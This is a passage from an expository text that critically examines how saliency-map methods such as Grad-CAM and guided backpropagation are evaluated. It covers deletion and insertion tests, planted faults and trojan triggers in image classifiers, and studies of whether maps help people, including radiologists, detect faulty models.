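A randomization test can reject a map that doesn't depend on the trained weights, but it can't show that the marked pixels affected the prediction. Testing that requires changing the pixels and running the network again. To make occlusion maps for the Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues covered each photograph patch by patch and recorded how much the class score changed each time. They then ranked the pixels of the occlusion map and of each saliency map and correlated the two rankings. The table gives the average rank correlation over 2,510 PASCAL photographs.

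| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

All five values are low. A rank correlation of 0.26 in a single picture means that one ranking accounts for about 7 per cent of the variance in the other. Guided Grad-CAM's lead over Grad-CAM is too small to matter.

Some of the disagreement may come from the occlusion maps. If the network can recognise a dog from either ear alone, covering one ear changes nothing, and the occlusion map leaves both blank. Occlusion maps are also blocky, so the thin lines of a guided backpropagation map can't match them pixel by pixel, even when the lines lie in the right patches.

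### Deletion and insertion curves

Later tests remove many pixels together. A deletion curve starts with the full image, removes pixels in the order the map ranks them, and plots the probability of the class. If the map ranks the important pixels first, the probability falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. Here is an example with five measurements:

| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
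|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the map's order | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| In random order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

The first area is 0.25 × (0.9/2 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1/2) = 0.30. Measuring only at 0, 50 and 100 per cent would give 0.35 for the same map, so areas are comparable only when the steps are the same.

An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better. If the probabilities for the same map are 0.1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the area is 0.675.

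Restoring the top 25 per cent of the pixels gives the same picture as removing the bottom 75 per cent, provided that the insertion and deletion tests use the same fill. Reversing a random order gives another random order, so its insertion and deletion areas are equal on average, and insertion minus deletion is about 0 whatever the fill. For the map in the example, the difference is 0.675 − 0.30 = 0.375.

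### Average drop and retraining

Average drop measures how much confidence the network loses when it sees only what the map marks. The program multiplies the image by the normalized map, which darkens the unmarked parts, and runs the network again. If p is the class's probability for the full image and q its probability for the masked one, then over N images:

average drop = (100/N) Σ max(0, p − q)/p

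A fall from 0.9 to 0.45 is a drop of 50 per cent. Lower values are better.

Remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, addresses the objection that a network has never seen masked pictures. It removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the results and measures its accuracy. The further the accuracy falls, the more information the removed pixels held. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that several methods, including guided backpropagation and the input gradient, scored close to a random ranking.

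This historical result doesn't settle whether guided maps are faithful. The retrained network can learn to use evidence that the original network ignored, so we learn more from ROAR about the images than about the network under study. The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If a program greys out a bird exactly, the new network can learn to recognise the bird from its grey outline. A later method, ROAD, reduces this problem by filling the gaps with values similar to the surrounding pixels.

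### How the fill changes the result

If the network is not retrained on the altered pictures, the probability may fall because they look unlike its training images rather than because evidence is missing. The fill colour can also add evidence. For a network that reads white digits on black, a white fill adds strokes instead of erasing them as a black fill would.

The breast MRI experiment in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* shows how large these effects can be. It used 116 test scans and a transformer that sorts scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". Patches were removed in steps of 5 per cent, using four different methods. Three methods filled the patches with black, white or the lowest value in each scan. The black and white fills lay far outside the range of values in the test scans. The fourth method, attention masking, uses no fill and makes the transformer's attention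 steps skip the patch. The table gives deletion areas, where lower is better.

| Ranking | Black | White | Lowest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With the black fill, every map scores about the same as a random order, probably because a few black patches are enough to make the network's output nearly identical for every scan. The scores are averages over the three classes, and three probabilities that add up to 1 average 0.33, which is close to every value in the black-fill column. With attention masking, Grad-CAM scores 0.176 better than a random order.

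The paper's results support a weaker claim than its conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement strategy. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout (attention rollout weighted by class gradients) swap ranks, but they never differ by more than 0.010, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap. They have the two lowest areas in every column. For another method, GMAR, the paper gives 0.412 in one table and 0.445 in another for what appears to be the same test, a larger difference than any between the top two methods. The replacement strategy mainly determines whether the test can detect a good map at all.

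HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM with all four methods of removal. Draelos and Carin's proof covers convolutional networks with a single fully connected layer, so this result doesn't contradict it, but it shows that the guarantee can't be assumed for a transformer.

The same experiment compared maps made for one class with maps that are the same for every class. Averaging Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, with absolute gradients, raised its deletion area under attention masking from 0.336 to 0.475. Plain attention rollout, which produces the same map for every class, scored 0.413. So Grad-CAM's lead over rollout seems to depend on making maps for a specific class, although taking absolute gradients may also have made the averaged maps worse. All of these results come from one network, which classified only 57 per cent of the scans correctly.

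### Why larger maps lose less confidence

A map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged, so its average drop is zero, although it explains nothing. Brightening a map also usually lowers its average drop. For example, taking the square root of every value turns 0.25 into 0.5, which makes the masked image brighter. The ranking of the values doesn't change, so the deletion and insertion curves stay the same.

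*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) reports a large difference of this kind. It compares Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++ on 200 test images, using a small convolutional network trained to recognise 38 hand signs.

| Ranking | Deletion area | Insertion area | Average drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.211 | 0.605 | not measured |
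| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.40 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.71 |

The Grad-CAM++ maps covered little more than the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and some of its surroundings. Ahmed and Syfullah conclude that the network uses evidence from the whole hand, so the Grad-CAM++ maps are sharper but less faithful because they leave out some of that evidence.

The average drop can't establish whether a map shows what the network relied on. A picture that is dark except for a few fingers is unlike any training image, and the network might fail on it even if it normally used only the fingers. A random map with the same total brightness would have shown how much of the 97 per cent drop comes from the darkness alone, but this measure had no such control.

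Deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels, and they also favour Grad-CAM, though by a much smaller gap. That is better evidence for its ranking. Removing the pixels that Grad-CAM++ ranked highest lowered the probability far faster than removing random ones, so those pixels did matter. The broader map may still have an advantage, because if a compact map is zero over most of the picture, the order of the zero pixels is arbitrary. Comparing the two methods at equal area, for example by keeping the top 20 per cent of each map's pixels, would test the paper's interpretation more directly.

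Measures that keep the highlighted region can rank maps differently from measures that remove it. Besides average drop, Khadka and colleagues measured how much confidence fell when they masked the highlighted region, where a larger fall is better. The table shows the results for four methods on their three VGG networks.

| Method | Loss when only the marked region remains (lower is better) | Loss when the marked region is masked (higher is better) |
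|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 0.168 | 0.522 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.191 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.208 | 0.522 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.241 | 0.540 |

Ablation-CAM ranked last on the first measure and first on the second. Its maps also had the lowest average brightness of the four methods, which would worsen its score only on the first measure. Grad-CAM did better than Grad-CAM++ on both measures for ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and Inception-v3.

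Khadka and colleagues also report a combined score, the harmonic mean of three quantities. One of these falls as the map gets brighter and reaches zero for a map of all ones. The combined score is then zero too, which rules out the most obvious way to score well with a map that explains nothing. But how much the score penalises brightness is a convention, and a bright map is correct for a network that really uses the whole picture.

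### Scattered pixels and compact regions

The order of removal also determines the shape of the gaps. A random order scatters them over the whole picture, while following a Grad-CAM map removes one compact region after another. One pattern may disrupt the network more than the other, regardless of the evidence each removes.

Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, ran the same tests on 200 photographs of healthy and diseased crops, with a similar small network. Grad-CAM again had a lower average drop than Grad-CAM++, 41.5 against 61.6 per cent. But on deletion both maps did worse than a random order, with areas of 0.356 and 0.340 against 0.225. On insertion they did slightly better than random, with 0.932 and 0.925 against 0.902.

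Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the frame and shows signs of disease all over, so the network can still recognise it after losing one region. This is plausible, but their robustness test suggests another reason. Strong added noise cut the network's accuracy to 20 per cent, while accuracy stayed above 90 per cent under all but the most severe blur. Scattered gaps may therefore have disrupted this network's predictions before they removed much evidence.

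The random scores also suggest that the deletion and insertion tests used different fills. The paper describes a blurred fill for both, which should give a random order about the same area in each test, but the areas were 0.225 for deletion and 0.902 for insertion. The sign language experiment has the same discrepancy, with areas of 0.211 and 0.605. In the breast MRI experiment, which used attention masking for both tests, the areas were 0.512 and 0.505, as expected.

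After seeing the results, Mandal and colleagues call deletion the less informative test for these pictures and rely on insertion and average drop. They may be right, but almost any map will pass if a tester can decide afterwards which measures count.

### A benchmark in which the rankings reverse

The shape of the gaps matters even more when a comparison includes both heatmaps and pixel-level maps. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, presented such a comparison at a workshop of CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference. They tested 11 methods on ImageNet and ten sets of medical images, using ResNet-50 and two transformers, ViT-Base and CLIP. These are some of the results for ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with the difference between the two areas added:

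| Method | Insertion area | Deletion area | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 | 0.083 | 0.481 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.165 | 0.465 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.368 | 0.056 | 0.312 |
| Occlusion | 0.248 | 0.073 | 0.175 |
| Input gradient | 0.187 | 0.086 | 0.101 |

Grad-CAM has the best insertion score of all 11 methods and the worst deletion score. Restoring its top pixels brings back a connected piece of the object, which the network can recognise. Removing the top pixels of a gradient map leaves small holes all over the picture. Even the noisy input gradient has about half of Grad-CAM's deletion area, so a low deletion area here is weak evidence of a good map. The tables don't include a random pixel order, which would have shown how weak this evidence is.

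Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score removes much of this effect, if both use the same fill. Random maps should then score near zero, whether they consist of scattered pixels or large blobs. On this measure, Grad-CAM clearly outscores guided backpropagation on ImageNet, as it did in the original occlusion test.

Occlusion did poorly on insertion, with the ninth-best score. The patch was only 10 by 10 pixels, and covering so little of a photograph may hardly change the prediction. The quality of an occlusion map depends on the patch size, so it is not a neutral standard for judging other maps.

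The ranking of methods changes again on medical images. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best deletion score and the worst insertion score on both tissue slides (PathMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST), the reverse of its results on ImageNet. On skin lesions (DermaMNIST), insertion minus deletion was −0.129 for Grad-CAM and 0.199 for guided backpropagation. On breast ultrasound, most methods had areas under the deletion curve between 0.72 and 0.92. The network evidently stayed confident with most of the picture removed, so the test gives little evidence of which parts it used.

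*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* ranks guided backpropagation first on ImageNet with ResNet-50, with an average rank of 3.83 across six measures, and Grad-CAM second, at 4.50. However, two of the measures, PIC and AIC, have identical values throughout. If they are counted as one, guided backpropagation stays first at 3.8 and Grad-CAM's average rank worsens to 5.2. Another measure, sensitivity, records how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. It measures stability rather than faithfulness, so a map that never changed would get a perfect score. Leaving it out as well puts guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad level at 3.75, followed by Grad-CAM at 4.0.

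For ViT-Base and CLIP on ImageNet, guided backpropagation has exactly the same insertion and deletion scores as the input gradient. These transformers have no ReLUs for the guided rule to change, so guided backpropagation's ranks on these two models are ranks of the input gradient.

### Whether a score carries over to another network

Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, tested whether more accurate networks have more faithful maps. They used VGG16, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, and trained each on ten sets of 80 ImageNet classes. For three of those sets, they evaluated ten stages of each training run, with accuracies from about 10 to 80 per cent. This gave them 90 model states, which are not independent because they come from only nine training runs.

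Grad-CAM was tested with faithfulness correlation, which removes sets of pixels, adds up the map's values in each set, and correlates these sums with the changes in the prediction. The score showed no consistent trend with accuracy in any of the three architectures. The abstract reports that faithfulness improves with training in ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, but that result comes from other measures and from CRAFT, a method that explains predictions by recurring visual concepts.

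Grad-CAM maps changed more under small disturbances as VGG16 and ResNet50 became more accurate, and their sensitivity for ConvNeXt-Tiny rose slightly late in training, although the abstract also reports lower sensitivity as training progresses. The maps also became sparser, most of all for VGG16. Comparing early and late stages by average drop would therefore have mixed a change in faithfulness with a change in the size of the highlighted area.

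Results for transformers differ even more between studies. Grad-CAM did badly in Khadka and colleagues' test and no better than random on semiconductor wafers. But it was one of the two best class-specific methods for breast MRI, and it had the highest insertion score for ViT-Base in Kowsar and colleagues' benchmark. The studies used different measures and images, and they may also have used different layers and treated the class token differently. A good score for Grad-CAM on a transformer therefore supports only the version that the study tested.

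The most consistent result is that Grad-CAM had a lower average drop than Grad-CAM++ on hand signs, on crops and in all three groups of networks in Khadka and colleagues' study. But Lerma and Lucas's masking test on VGG-16 favoured Grad-CAM++, and all of these comparisons are open to the objection about map size.

### A short protocol

The following procedure tests a map for one network and one set of images. It takes many forward passes but no retraining.

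1. **Fix the choices first.** Before looking at any scores, write down the layer, the target class, the measures and the fill. Use the class the network predicted.

2. **Run deletion and insertion with the same fill.** Steps of 5 per cent are fine enough for most purposes. Remove blocks of pixels instead of single pixels, and use the same blocks for every method. Repeat the test with a second fill, such as a blurred copy instead of the average colour. For a transformer, add attention masking. Report both areas as well as their difference.

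3. **Include a random map of the same kind.** For Grad-CAM, shuffle the cells of the heatmap before enlarging it. This keeps the brightness and the size of the blobs but destroys the information about position. If random insertion and deletion areas differ by much, the two tests probably don't use the same fill.

4. **Add a map that marks the centre.** Many photographs show the object in the middle, so a bright spot at the centre can score well without using the network. A map for a different class is another useful control, because it should do worse than the map for the predicted class.

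5. **Compare methods at equal area.** Keep the top 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the pixels from each map and measure the remaining probability. If average drop is necessary for comparison with older papers, give the average brightness of the maps next to it and run the shuffled map through the same test.

6. **Test the differences image by image.** Subtract one method's score from the other's for each picture and give a confidence interval for the average. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, then 200 images give a 95 per cent interval of about ±0.03. A gap of 0.007, like the one between the two insertion scores on crops, would be well within it.

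The report should state the network and its accuracy, the number of images, the exact layer, the fill, the block size and the steps. It should also include the full curves for the map and the controls, the share of images on which the map did worse than its shuffled copy, and both results if two measures disagree.

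## Finding faults in a model and informing people's decisions

Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to find a fault in a classifier, which they then repaired. They took a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet and trained it further to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 pictures of each from a popular image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine, but its accuracy on the test set was only 82 per cent. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network had labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. It made these errors because 78 per cent of the pictures of doctors in the search results showed men, and 93 per cent of the pictures of nurses showed women.

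The researchers then added female doctors and male nurses to the training set and kept the number of pictures per class the same. The retrained network scored 90 per cent on a more balanced test set, and its maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves. If the first network's 82 per cent came from the same test set, which the paper doesn't make clear, the error rate fell from 18 to 10 per cent.

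The retraining is better evidence of a gender bias than the maps are. A map shows only a location, so a highlighted face could also mean that the network relied on glasses or surgical caps. Selvaraju and colleagues supplied the idea of gender, which matched the mistakes and the counts. Someone without a map could have found the same pattern by sorting the misclassified pictures by gender. The case shows that a map can suggest the right hypothesis, but not that people find such a bias sooner with maps than without them.

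The maps also can't show how strong the bias was. A rule that calls every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would be right for about 85.5 per cent of the search results, the average of 78 and 93. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each job, it would be right half the time. So if the 82 per cent comes from a fairly balanced test set, the biased network must have used other evidence too, such as clothing.

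Selvaraju and colleagues also used Guided Grad-CAM to compare the maps for the correct and predicted classes in pictures that VGG-16 misclassified. Some mistakes came from pictures that fit more than one ImageNet label, and they conclude that seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations. Comparing the maps can help separate ambiguous labels from real faults. But the network can produce a sensible map even for a class to which it gives almost no probability, as it did for the cat in the "airliner" picture, so a sensible map is weak grounds for excusing a wrong prediction.

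### Two studies with crowd workers

In their first study with people, Selvaraju and colleagues chose photographs that contained exactly two labelled kinds of object. They made a map for one kind and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of the two kinds it showed. The 43 workers gave nine answers for each of 90 picture-class pairs, or 810 answers per method. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

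| Method | Alone | Multiplied by Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 44.44 | 61.23 |
| Deconvnet | 53.33 | 61.23 |

The paper reports the same figure for both products but also says Guided Grad-CAM did best of all the methods, so one of the figures may be a mistake.

Guessing between two answers gives a score of 50 per cent. A method whose two maps look alike should score about the same, because a viewer who names the more prominent object both times is right once and wrong once. Guided backpropagation's score of 44.44 per cent fits the earlier finding that its maps barely change with the class. Multiplying by Grad-CAM clearly helped, but workers still gave the wrong answer almost four times in ten.

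This study measured whether people can tell which class a map is for. A program that used a separate detector to find and cut out the named object would score close to 100 per cent, even though its picture would not depend on the classifier.

In the second study, which was about trust, Selvaraju and colleagues compared VGG-16 with AlexNet, which was less accurate on the same photographs (a mean average precision of 69.20 per cent against 79.09). They used only pictures that both networks had classified correctly. Each of 54 workers saw one map from each network, without knowing which was which, and rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to 2, where a positive score meant that VGG-16 seemed more reliable. The average was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

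Workers who learned nothing from the maps would have averaged about 0, so the maps did influence them, but it is less clear that they judged reliability. AlexNet's first filters are 11 by 11 pixels and VGG-16's are 3 by 3, and Nie and colleagues' theory predicts that guided backpropagation reconstructs an image better with small filters. VGG-16 may therefore have been rated higher because its maps looked better. Comparing two VGG-16 networks, one of them trained for less time, would have removed the difference in filter size.

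Guided Grad-CAM contains a guided backpropagation map, so the two scores in each study don't come from separate methods. The guided map alone scored 1.00, and using Grad-CAM to blank out part of it added 0.27 points. Neither study showed workers an ordinary Grad-CAM heatmap, the kind most papers print. The trust study also left out wrong predictions, so it can't show whether a map helps people notice them.

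### Planted faults

Researchers can test whether maps reveal faults by planting a fault in a network, so that they know what a good map should show. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested 15 methods this way, including guided backpropagation and the input gradient but not Grad-CAM.

For the first fault, they trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then sorted skies from bamboo forests with 97 per cent accuracy in pictures without an animal, so it had learned the backgrounds. They used SSIM to compare each map with two ideal maps. The first marks the whole background and leaves out the animal. The second weights this background by the map the method produces for the same background without an animal.

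Other faults concerned the labels and the choice of network. The table shows the results of the background test and of a test in which pictures of clothes were given to networks trained on something else.

| Comparison | Better if | Guided backpropagation | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map and plain background mask | high | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Map and weighted background mask | high | 0.82 | 0.83 |
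| Maps of clothes from a clothes network and a digit network | low | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Maps of clothes from a clothes network and an ImageNet network | low | 0.80 | 0.57 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that the methods can reveal a background fault. The scores make the evidence look stronger than it is. The weighted mask is built from each method's own output, so the method is partly compared with itself. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, scored 0.075 with the plain mask and 0.98 with the weighted one. The table of scores also has no row for a normal network, whose maps might mark some of the background too.

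The last two rows show that judging maps by eye can mislead. A guided map of a shirt looked much the same whether the network had learned to recognise clothes or handwritten digits. Part of the similarity comes from the black background, as with the MNIST digits. The rank correlation of the two guided maps was 0.51 for the digit network and 0.25 for the ImageNet network. For input gradients, it was about 0 in both cases.

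Mislabelled training pictures were even harder to spot. Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10 per cent of the bird and dog pictures, then compared the map for a mislabelled picture with the map from a network that had learned the correct label. The two maps were similar for every method, with an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99. They also reset the weights of a network's upper layers, as in the randomization test, and guided backpropagation again failed to show the fault.

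### Faults that the user does not expect

In the bird and dog experiment, the tester knew that the background was the problem. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when the user has no such suspicion. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each set, they added a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one class, such as the hand X-rays of children before puberty.

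To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network faulty if more than 85 per cent of these pictures switched to the class with the signal, and normal if fewer than 10 per cent did so for any signal or class. They then compared maps using SSIM. The table gives the results for guided backpropagation with the hospital tag, with those for the input gradient in parentheses.

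| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map of a tagged picture, and a map that marks only the tag | 0.81 (0.65) | 0.76 (0.51) | 0.88 (0.71) |
| Normal network's map of a tagged picture, and a map that marks only the tag | 0.61 (0.56) | 0.63 (0.42) | 0.81 (0.76) |
| Faulty and normal networks' maps of a picture without a tag | 0.75 (0.37) | 0.66 (0.32) | 0.64 (0.42) |

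Guided backpropagation scored highest of the four methods in the first row, so it marked the tag well when the network relied on it. But it also marked the tag when the network didn't use it. Someone who sees a bright tag in a guided map could easily conclude, wrongly, that a normal network relies on the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues therefore call guided backpropagation more prone to false alarms than the other methods. Subtracting the second row from the first gives a result more favorable to guided backpropagation, with differences of 0.20, 0.13 and 0.07, compared with 0.09, 0.09 and −0.05 for the input gradient. On the dog photographs, the input gradient looked more like a map of the tag for a normal network than for a network that depended on the tag. Guided backpropagation separated the two kinds of network slightly better, but a user with only one network cannot make this comparison.

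All the methods failed on the blurred background. Guided backpropagation's score in the first comparison fell to 0.13 for hands, 0.31 for knees and 0.35 for dogs. This drop is expected of a method that draws edges, because a tag has sharp edges, while blurring removes edges.

The third row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at pictures without one. Guided maps from the faulty and normal networks were similar, so this user couldn't detect the fault from them. The lower values for input gradients don't show that those maps would reveal the fault, because there was no second normal network to serve as a baseline.

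Even a perfect method could fail this test, because a faulty network has to decide by other features when the picture has no tag, and a faithful map would show those features. The fault is visible only in pictures that contain the signal, in the map for the class that the signal predicts. Adebayo and colleagues also advise practitioners to check these maps. Finding a rare signal this way takes many pictures. If 1 per cent of pictures have a tag, a person who looks at 50 random ones has a 39 per cent chance of seeing any tag. It is more efficient to look at the training pictures of each class side by side and ask what they share besides the object.

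### Implanted triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted faults called trojans, which make a network give a wrong label whenever a certain trigger appears. A smiley emoji anywhere in a photograph made their ResNet-50 label the image "bullfrog" 95.8 per cent of the time. They trained the network to make such errors by pasting a 64-by-64-pixel patch into 1 in every 3,000 training images and changing the label. Accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test would give little hint of the trojans.

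One study applied 16 methods from the Captum library to 100 images containing a trigger patch, using a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19. A good map should mark the patch, so the study correlated each map with a mask that was 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. An edge detector served as the baseline.

Only occlusion beat the edge detector consistently. Five other methods, including the input gradient, did slightly better than the edge detector on average, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not. Casper and colleagues did not test the plain Grad-CAM heatmap.

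The correlation is higher for maps that fill the whole patch, which covers 8.2 per cent of the image. If a map marked a tenth of the pixels in the patch, perhaps the outline of the smiley, and nothing outside it, a viewer would find the trigger at once, but the correlation would be only 0.30. The measure therefore favours occlusion, which produces solid blocks, over methods that draw thin lines. This bias doesn't explain why a guided map scores lower than an edge detector, which also draws thin lines and draws them all over the picture.

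The paper's survey of 1,000 people tested only methods that generate pictures designed to make the model give a chosen output, so nobody looked at the saliency maps in this comparison. The methods surveyed can work even if the user has no image with the trigger. Participants had to pick the true trigger from eight options. Even with the best of these methods, they chose correctly less than half the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing.

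A saliency map is at a disadvantage in a real search for trojans, because the user must already have a picture that contains the trigger. A photograph of a wallet with a green star on it, labelled "orangutan", is suspicious even without a map. Casper and colleagues add that networks learn trojans unusually strongly, so ordinary faults may be harder to find.

### Whether people reject a faulty network

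Even when a map marks a fault, it may not change anyone's mind about the model. For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs, each with the network's prediction and a map, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the network for sale.

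The maps were input gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. Their median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 respectively with a normal network, and 2, 2 and 3 with a network that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the maps of the second network marked the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended it anyway. They rejected networks with the other planted faults more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. The paper acknowledges that participants might rely less on the predictions in a task they know nothing about.

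The 2022 study of unexpected signals had 200 participants and added a control group that saw only predictions. It also told some participants about possible spurious signals. These are the median ratings for the control group and for SmoothGrad, on the same scale:

| | Normal network | Faulty network |
|---|---|---|
| No warning, predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| No warning, SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 |
| Warning, predictions only | 3 | 4 |
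| Warning, SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 |

SmoothGrad lowered the rating of the faulty network by one point, to the middle of the scale. People became unsure of the network but didn't reject it, even after a warning. One point is a small difference, since the control group with a warning rated the faulty network one point higher than the normal one. Only TCAV led participants to reject the faulty network, with a median rating of 2, and only after a warning. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user names, so the user has to think of the hospital tag before TCAV can test for it.

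Neither study showed people Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM's smooth heatmaps are easier to read than gradient maps, so participants might have done better with them. They might also have been more easily persuaded by a wrong heatmap, as in Draelos and Carin's survey, where workers tended to prefer Grad-CAM to the more faithful HiResCAM.

### Heatmaps and doctors' marks

Medical papers often judge a map by comparing it with an expert's outline of the disease. *MedicalPatchNet*, which presents a self-explaining chest X-ray classifier, uses CheXlocalize, a collection of X-rays with expert outlines for ten findings. It scores the maps by their hit rate in the pointing game, with the expert's outline in place of the object. The new classifier and a standard network were about equally good at detecting the ten findings, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.907 and 0.908. The two networks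 may still use different evidence, so a difference between their hit rates could come from the networks or from the maps.

A low hit rate can have several causes. The network may be at fault if it relies on something other than the disease, such as a hospital tag, and a faithful map will then miss the outline. Or the network may rely on the disease, but the map may also highlight places the network didn't use, as happens when Grad-CAM averages the gradients. The outline can also be a poor standard, because a doctor marks the whole lesion, while a network may need only its edge or may recognise the disease by its effects elsewhere in the body.

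Covering the two regions separately helps to tell these causes apart. The table applies only if the fill itself doesn't disturb the network, which needs to be checked separately by covering a patch of the same size elsewhere in the image.

| Covering the expert's outline | Covering the map's region | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability falls sharply | Little change | The map missed what the network used |
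| Little change | Probability falls sharply | The network used something the expert did not mark |
| Probability falls sharply | Probability falls sharply | The network used both regions |
| Little change | Little change | Either region may be enough by itself, or the evidence lies elsewhere |

In the last case, the next step is to cover both regions together.

A map that matches the outline needs the same test. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* points out that a heatmap can overlap a lesion because of the structure of the image or the way the software prepared it, even if the network used other evidence. In one malignant breast scan, all the class-specific methods marked the lesion, although their deletion scores over the test set differed considerably. A heatmap can also miss the expected region because the network did use other evidence, as with the huskies in the snow. The heatmap that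 looks wrong to a doctor may then be the most useful one in the set.

*PulmoX-Net* reports a review in which clinicians looked at 100 Grad-CAM heatmaps from a network that sorts chest X-rays into nine categories. They judged that 95 per cent of the heatmaps agreed fully or partly with the expected abnormality, and rated clinical plausibility at 4.39 out of 5 on average. All 100 heatmaps came from correct predictions, so the review can't show whether heatmaps look different when the network is wrong. It also measures only plausibility. Nine per cent of the heatmaps visibly marked artefacts, which is the most interesting result for someone looking for faults. If covering those artefacts changed the predictions, the network would have been relying on them to reach correct answers.

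### Radiologists who read scans with heatmaps

A more direct test is whether doctors make better decisions with a heatmap. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent (from about 30 mistakes to about 1), and they needed about 25 per cent less time.

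The order of the readings could explain some of this improvement. The radiologists all read the scans without heatmaps first, so they had already seen each scan when they read it with a heatmap. If half of them had started with the heatmaps, comparing the two groups would have separated the effect of practice from that of the heatmaps.

The heatmap also reveals the network's prediction, because a bright spot on a lung indicates a possible tumour there. This is useful if the network is usually right. A third reading with the prediction but no heatmap would show what the heatmap adds. The heatmaps in this study located lesions well, with their brightest point on the lesion in 91 per cent of cases. They failed to mark the lesion properly in about three to five images, mostly of nodules smaller than 3 millimetres or faint nodules near the edge of the lung. Radiologists are also likely to overlook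 such nodules, and a blank heatmap might increase that risk.

People may make more accurate decisions when they see maps without having learned when to trust the network. Suppose a network answers yes or no and is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without maps, people accept 70 per cent of its answers, whether right or wrong. They make the correct decision 62 times, by accepting 56 right answers and rejecting 6 wrong ones. Now suppose that attractive maps lead them to accept 90 per cent, again whether right or wrong. They accept 72 right answers and reject 2 wrong ones, so they are correct 74 times. Their accuracy has risen by 12 percentage points, although they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones and now accept 18 wrong answers instead of 14.

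A study can separate these effects by testing both a normal network and one with a planted fault, and by showing some doctors only the predictions and others the predictions with maps. It should count how often doctors accept wrong predictions separately from how often they reject right ones. A third group could see maps from a different patient's scan, or maps shuffled like the controls in a deletion test. If these maps raise confidence as much as the real ones, people are responding to the presence of a picture rather than to what it shows. The researchers should also compute the maps themselves, because someone can alter a model so that its maps mislead, as Adebayo and colleagues note in their review of earlier work.
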